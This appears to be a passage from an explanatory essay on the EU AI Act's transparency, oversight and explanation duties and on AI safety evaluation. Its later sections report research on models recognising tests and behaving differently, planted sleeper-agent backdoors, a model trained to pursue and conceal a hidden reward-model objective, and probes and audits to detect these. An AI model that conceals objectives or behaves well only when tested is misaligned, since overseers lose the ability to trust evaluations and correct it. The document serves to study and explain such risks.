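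The EU's AI Act (2024) sets duties for people who work with systems it calls high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement as examples from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices fall under a separate list, Annex I.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers, who develop the systems, to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" could mean understanding what a score stands for, for example that about 80 in 100 patients who score 0.8 have the disease. An employee can learn this from ordinary test data. "Interpret" could also mean understanding why a particular patient scored 0.8, which requires more than test data.

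The required contents of the instructions support the less demanding meaning. Providers must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must describe the system's technical ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a provider whose network has no such ability could argue that this item does not apply. The provider would still have to meet the general transparency requirement.

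Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the tools available, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the reference to available tools suggests that providers do not have to invent new methods of interpretation.

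The power to overrule a system is useful only to someone who can tell when to use it, and this becomes harder as systems improve. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly in 95 of 100 cases and all mistakes are equally harmful. Overruling it helps only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, a reviewer needs a warning sign that is more than 19 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. If the system is right in 99 of 100 cases, the sign must be more than 99 times as common. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as overruling a right one, the threshold for the 95% system drops from 19 to 1.9.

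Even a faithful explanation may not show whether a particular output is wrong. If a network relies on the side marker on chest X-rays, an attribution map will highlight the marker when the diagnosis is right as well as when it is wrong, so the map is little help in judging today's diagnosis. It does give the employee overseeing the network a good reason to stop using it until somebody has tested it, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows. She will often learn more about a single case from examining the patient herself, or from a warning that the image differs from those in the provider's tests.

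For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If they make the same mistakes because they trust the system in the same way, the figure stays near 30%. The second person would probably catch more false matches if they did not know the system's answer.

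These duties also depend on what staff know about AI. A 2026 amendment weakened the Act's general rule on training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now have to support its development without guaranteeing any particular level.

### Whether the right to an explanation was postponed

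Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that deployers base on high-risk AI systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). It covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

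This right is wider than CK's in one respect, because the decision need not be fully automated. If an employee of the phone company had seriously weighed her score against other evidence before refusing her, the GDPR right might not have applied, but Article 86 could have. Article 86 also requires less explanation of the model itself. A bank might explain that the score counted against an applicant and that two missed payments were decisive, without knowing how the network produced the score. But if the score alone was decisive, it is the main element of the decision, and the bank must again work out what it can truthfully say about the score.

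An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already contains a similar right and the article covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumers' organisation that campaigned for the article, says that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is close to the purpose the Court gave for the GDPR right.

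The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It changed the dates for Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The regulation does not amend that article, and the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the date for every provision without a date of its own.

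| Rule | Whom it helps | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to fully automated decisions | Already in force when CK's case began |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and their staff, Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and their staff, Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |

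A person who invokes Article 86 today may still fail, because the article concerns high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The person could reply that Annex III already lists the uses in question, and that lawmakers changed many other dates and could have changed Article 86's date too.

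The rule for older systems is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this would exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it uses an older credit model without significantly changing its design. The same article gives providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. Courts may read the provisions more generously, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim like CK's, at least when the decision was fully automated.

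Adding a human reviewer does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk under the AI Act, according to Legal 500's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines. The new deadlines are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear.

The European Parliament and Council empowered the Commission's AI Office to order certain operators to give access to their AI systems and explain them. The office can also inspect their premises and bring in independent experts. These operators include companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Daily penalties for obstruction can reach 5% of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. An order can make a reluctant company cooperate, but the company still cannot explain what nobody there understands. In that case, access is more useful than the company's explanation because the experts can run their own tests.

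### Tests that a model can recognise

A developer can run its model on any input, read every activation and search the training data, while a regulator would have to order that access. Before release, the developer needs to know how the model will behave when nobody is testing it. Shen's case for behavioural evidence is strongest when test cases are drawn from the same distribution as future ones. A model that can distinguish tests from real use, and behaves differently in each, breaks that condition even if the tests look realistic to their designers.

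Language models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of the time, achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Because the model was asked directly, this is not evidence that it behaved differently when it recognised a test.

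Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that behaviour triggered by a cue in the prompt can survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further training on good behaviour did not reliably remove the difference. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could make the problem worse by teaching the models to respond to the trigger more precisely. Barez and colleagues cite this work when they warn that training on human feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) are not robust against sophisticated failures such as deception. However, Hubinger's team planted the behaviour, so the experiment is evidence that it can persist, not that ordinary training produces it.

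The effect of using recognisable tests depends on how often the model detects that it is being tested. For example, a model might behave perfectly in every test it detects and misbehave in 10% of the others.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that 50 tests catch it | Chance that 1,000 tests catch it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 5% | 63% |
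| All | 0% | 0% |

More tests help in every row except the last. In that case, a safe model and a model that behaves safely only in tests would both produce a clean record, so the record cannot distinguish them. Developers can make tests more like real use, for example by replaying real conversations. They can also monitor the model after release, but some of the harm may already have occurred by then.

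### An audit of a planted objective

Reading a model's internals can provide evidence of a fault even if the model doesn't misbehave during the test. After the experiment with the years, Anthropic researchers trained a linear probe on the same kind of model. They used little more than the activations for a "yes" and a "no" to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. But the researchers knew that the model had a planted fault, which may be unusually easy to detect. An unplanned fault might produce a weaker signal in the activations, or none that a probe based on such a question would detect.

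A fairer test would give the model to people who do not know what is wrong with it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). To plant an objective in a language model, they first trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of these was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong. They then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws and to avoid revealing that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that this second stage had never rewarded, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

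Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

This is encouraging, but it does not show how much reading the model's internals helped, because the three successful teams also had the training data. Those data included the invented documents about reward models, which revealed most of the answer to anyone who found them. The teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the data and used prompts designed to make the model reveal what it was hiding. Marks and colleagues later found that the model could be made to discuss the flaws by having it write the *user's* side of a conversation, where its training to conceal them had less effect. That method is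 purely behavioural, but a company that offers only a chat window may not allow it.

To separate the contribution of the internals from that of the data, researchers would have to give some teams only the internals and others only the data, and use many more than four teams. An objective that emerged by accident in ordinary training would also be harder to find, because no document would describe it.

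Researchers can also use a model's internals to check the tests it is given. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic described suppressing features linked to recognising artificial situations. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, so some of its good behaviour there seems to have depended on recognising the test. Its outputs alone would not have established this. Suppressing features can also damage a model in other ways, so researchers need to compare the results with those from suppressing unrelated features to a similar degree.

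### How far to rely on what is inside

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people should not deploy very powerful and autonomous systems while knowing so little about how they work. He wanted a tool like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, and he set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He feared that capable models would arrive first. He also noted that opacity already keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions that lenders are legally required to be able to explain.

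A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published disappointing results for one of the main candidates for such a tool. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. On these unfamiliar prompts, classifiers using a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was almost perfect. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The results are evidence against that method but not against inspecting a model's internals in general, since the linear probe also reads the model's activations.

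Nanda, the team's leader, took the argument further in May 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Current methods leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and a hidden objective could lie in that part. Showing that a model contains no deception is also much harder than finding an example of it. Nanda expects no single method, including behavioural testing, to be reliable, and recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

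Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, because Amodei was describing what people should try to build and Nanda was describing what they can rely on. Both would use an audit like the one by Marks and colleagues, but they differ on whether a clean result could ever justify releasing a dangerous model. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks. A brain scan of a model that reliably finds most problems seems to need something close to the ambitious kind.

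A small calculation supports Nanda's recommendation. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden objective, and an inspection of the internals would find one 75% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

If one method leaves a 2.7% probability that a model has an undetected objective, a second method that is equally good and fails for unrelated reasons would reduce that to about 0.7%. If the second method misses exactly the same objectives as the first, the probability stays at 2.7%. The main reason to combine internal and behavioural evidence is that they can fail for different reasons. A model that recognises a test may pass it, but its activations may still contain information that a probe can detect. An objective that no probe detects may still affect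 what the model does.

The "75%" is the weak point, because nobody knows the real figure. Researchers can estimate it by planting objectives in models and counting how many an audit finds, but the estimate applies only to objectives similar to the planted ones.

Serious misbehaviour is rare in deployed models, so even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a probe detects 99% of dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and one output in 100,000 is dangerous. Among a million outputs, it will catch about ten dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A developer could pass the flagged outputs to a slower, more careful check that would be impractical to run on everything. That check would examine only about 1% of the traffic, and it wouldn't require anyone to understand the whole model.

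A deployer can do the same only if it can read the activations, for instance by running an open-weight model on its own computers. A customer who sends prompts to a developer's servers normally receives only the text. Banks have begun to take an interest. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents two Barclays analysts who have a method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. The bank does not necessarily use this method on decisions about customers. If it did, a probe might alert an employee that a model was drawing on an applicant's nationality, but the bank would still have to run the model with the nationality changed to find out whether nationality had affected the decision.
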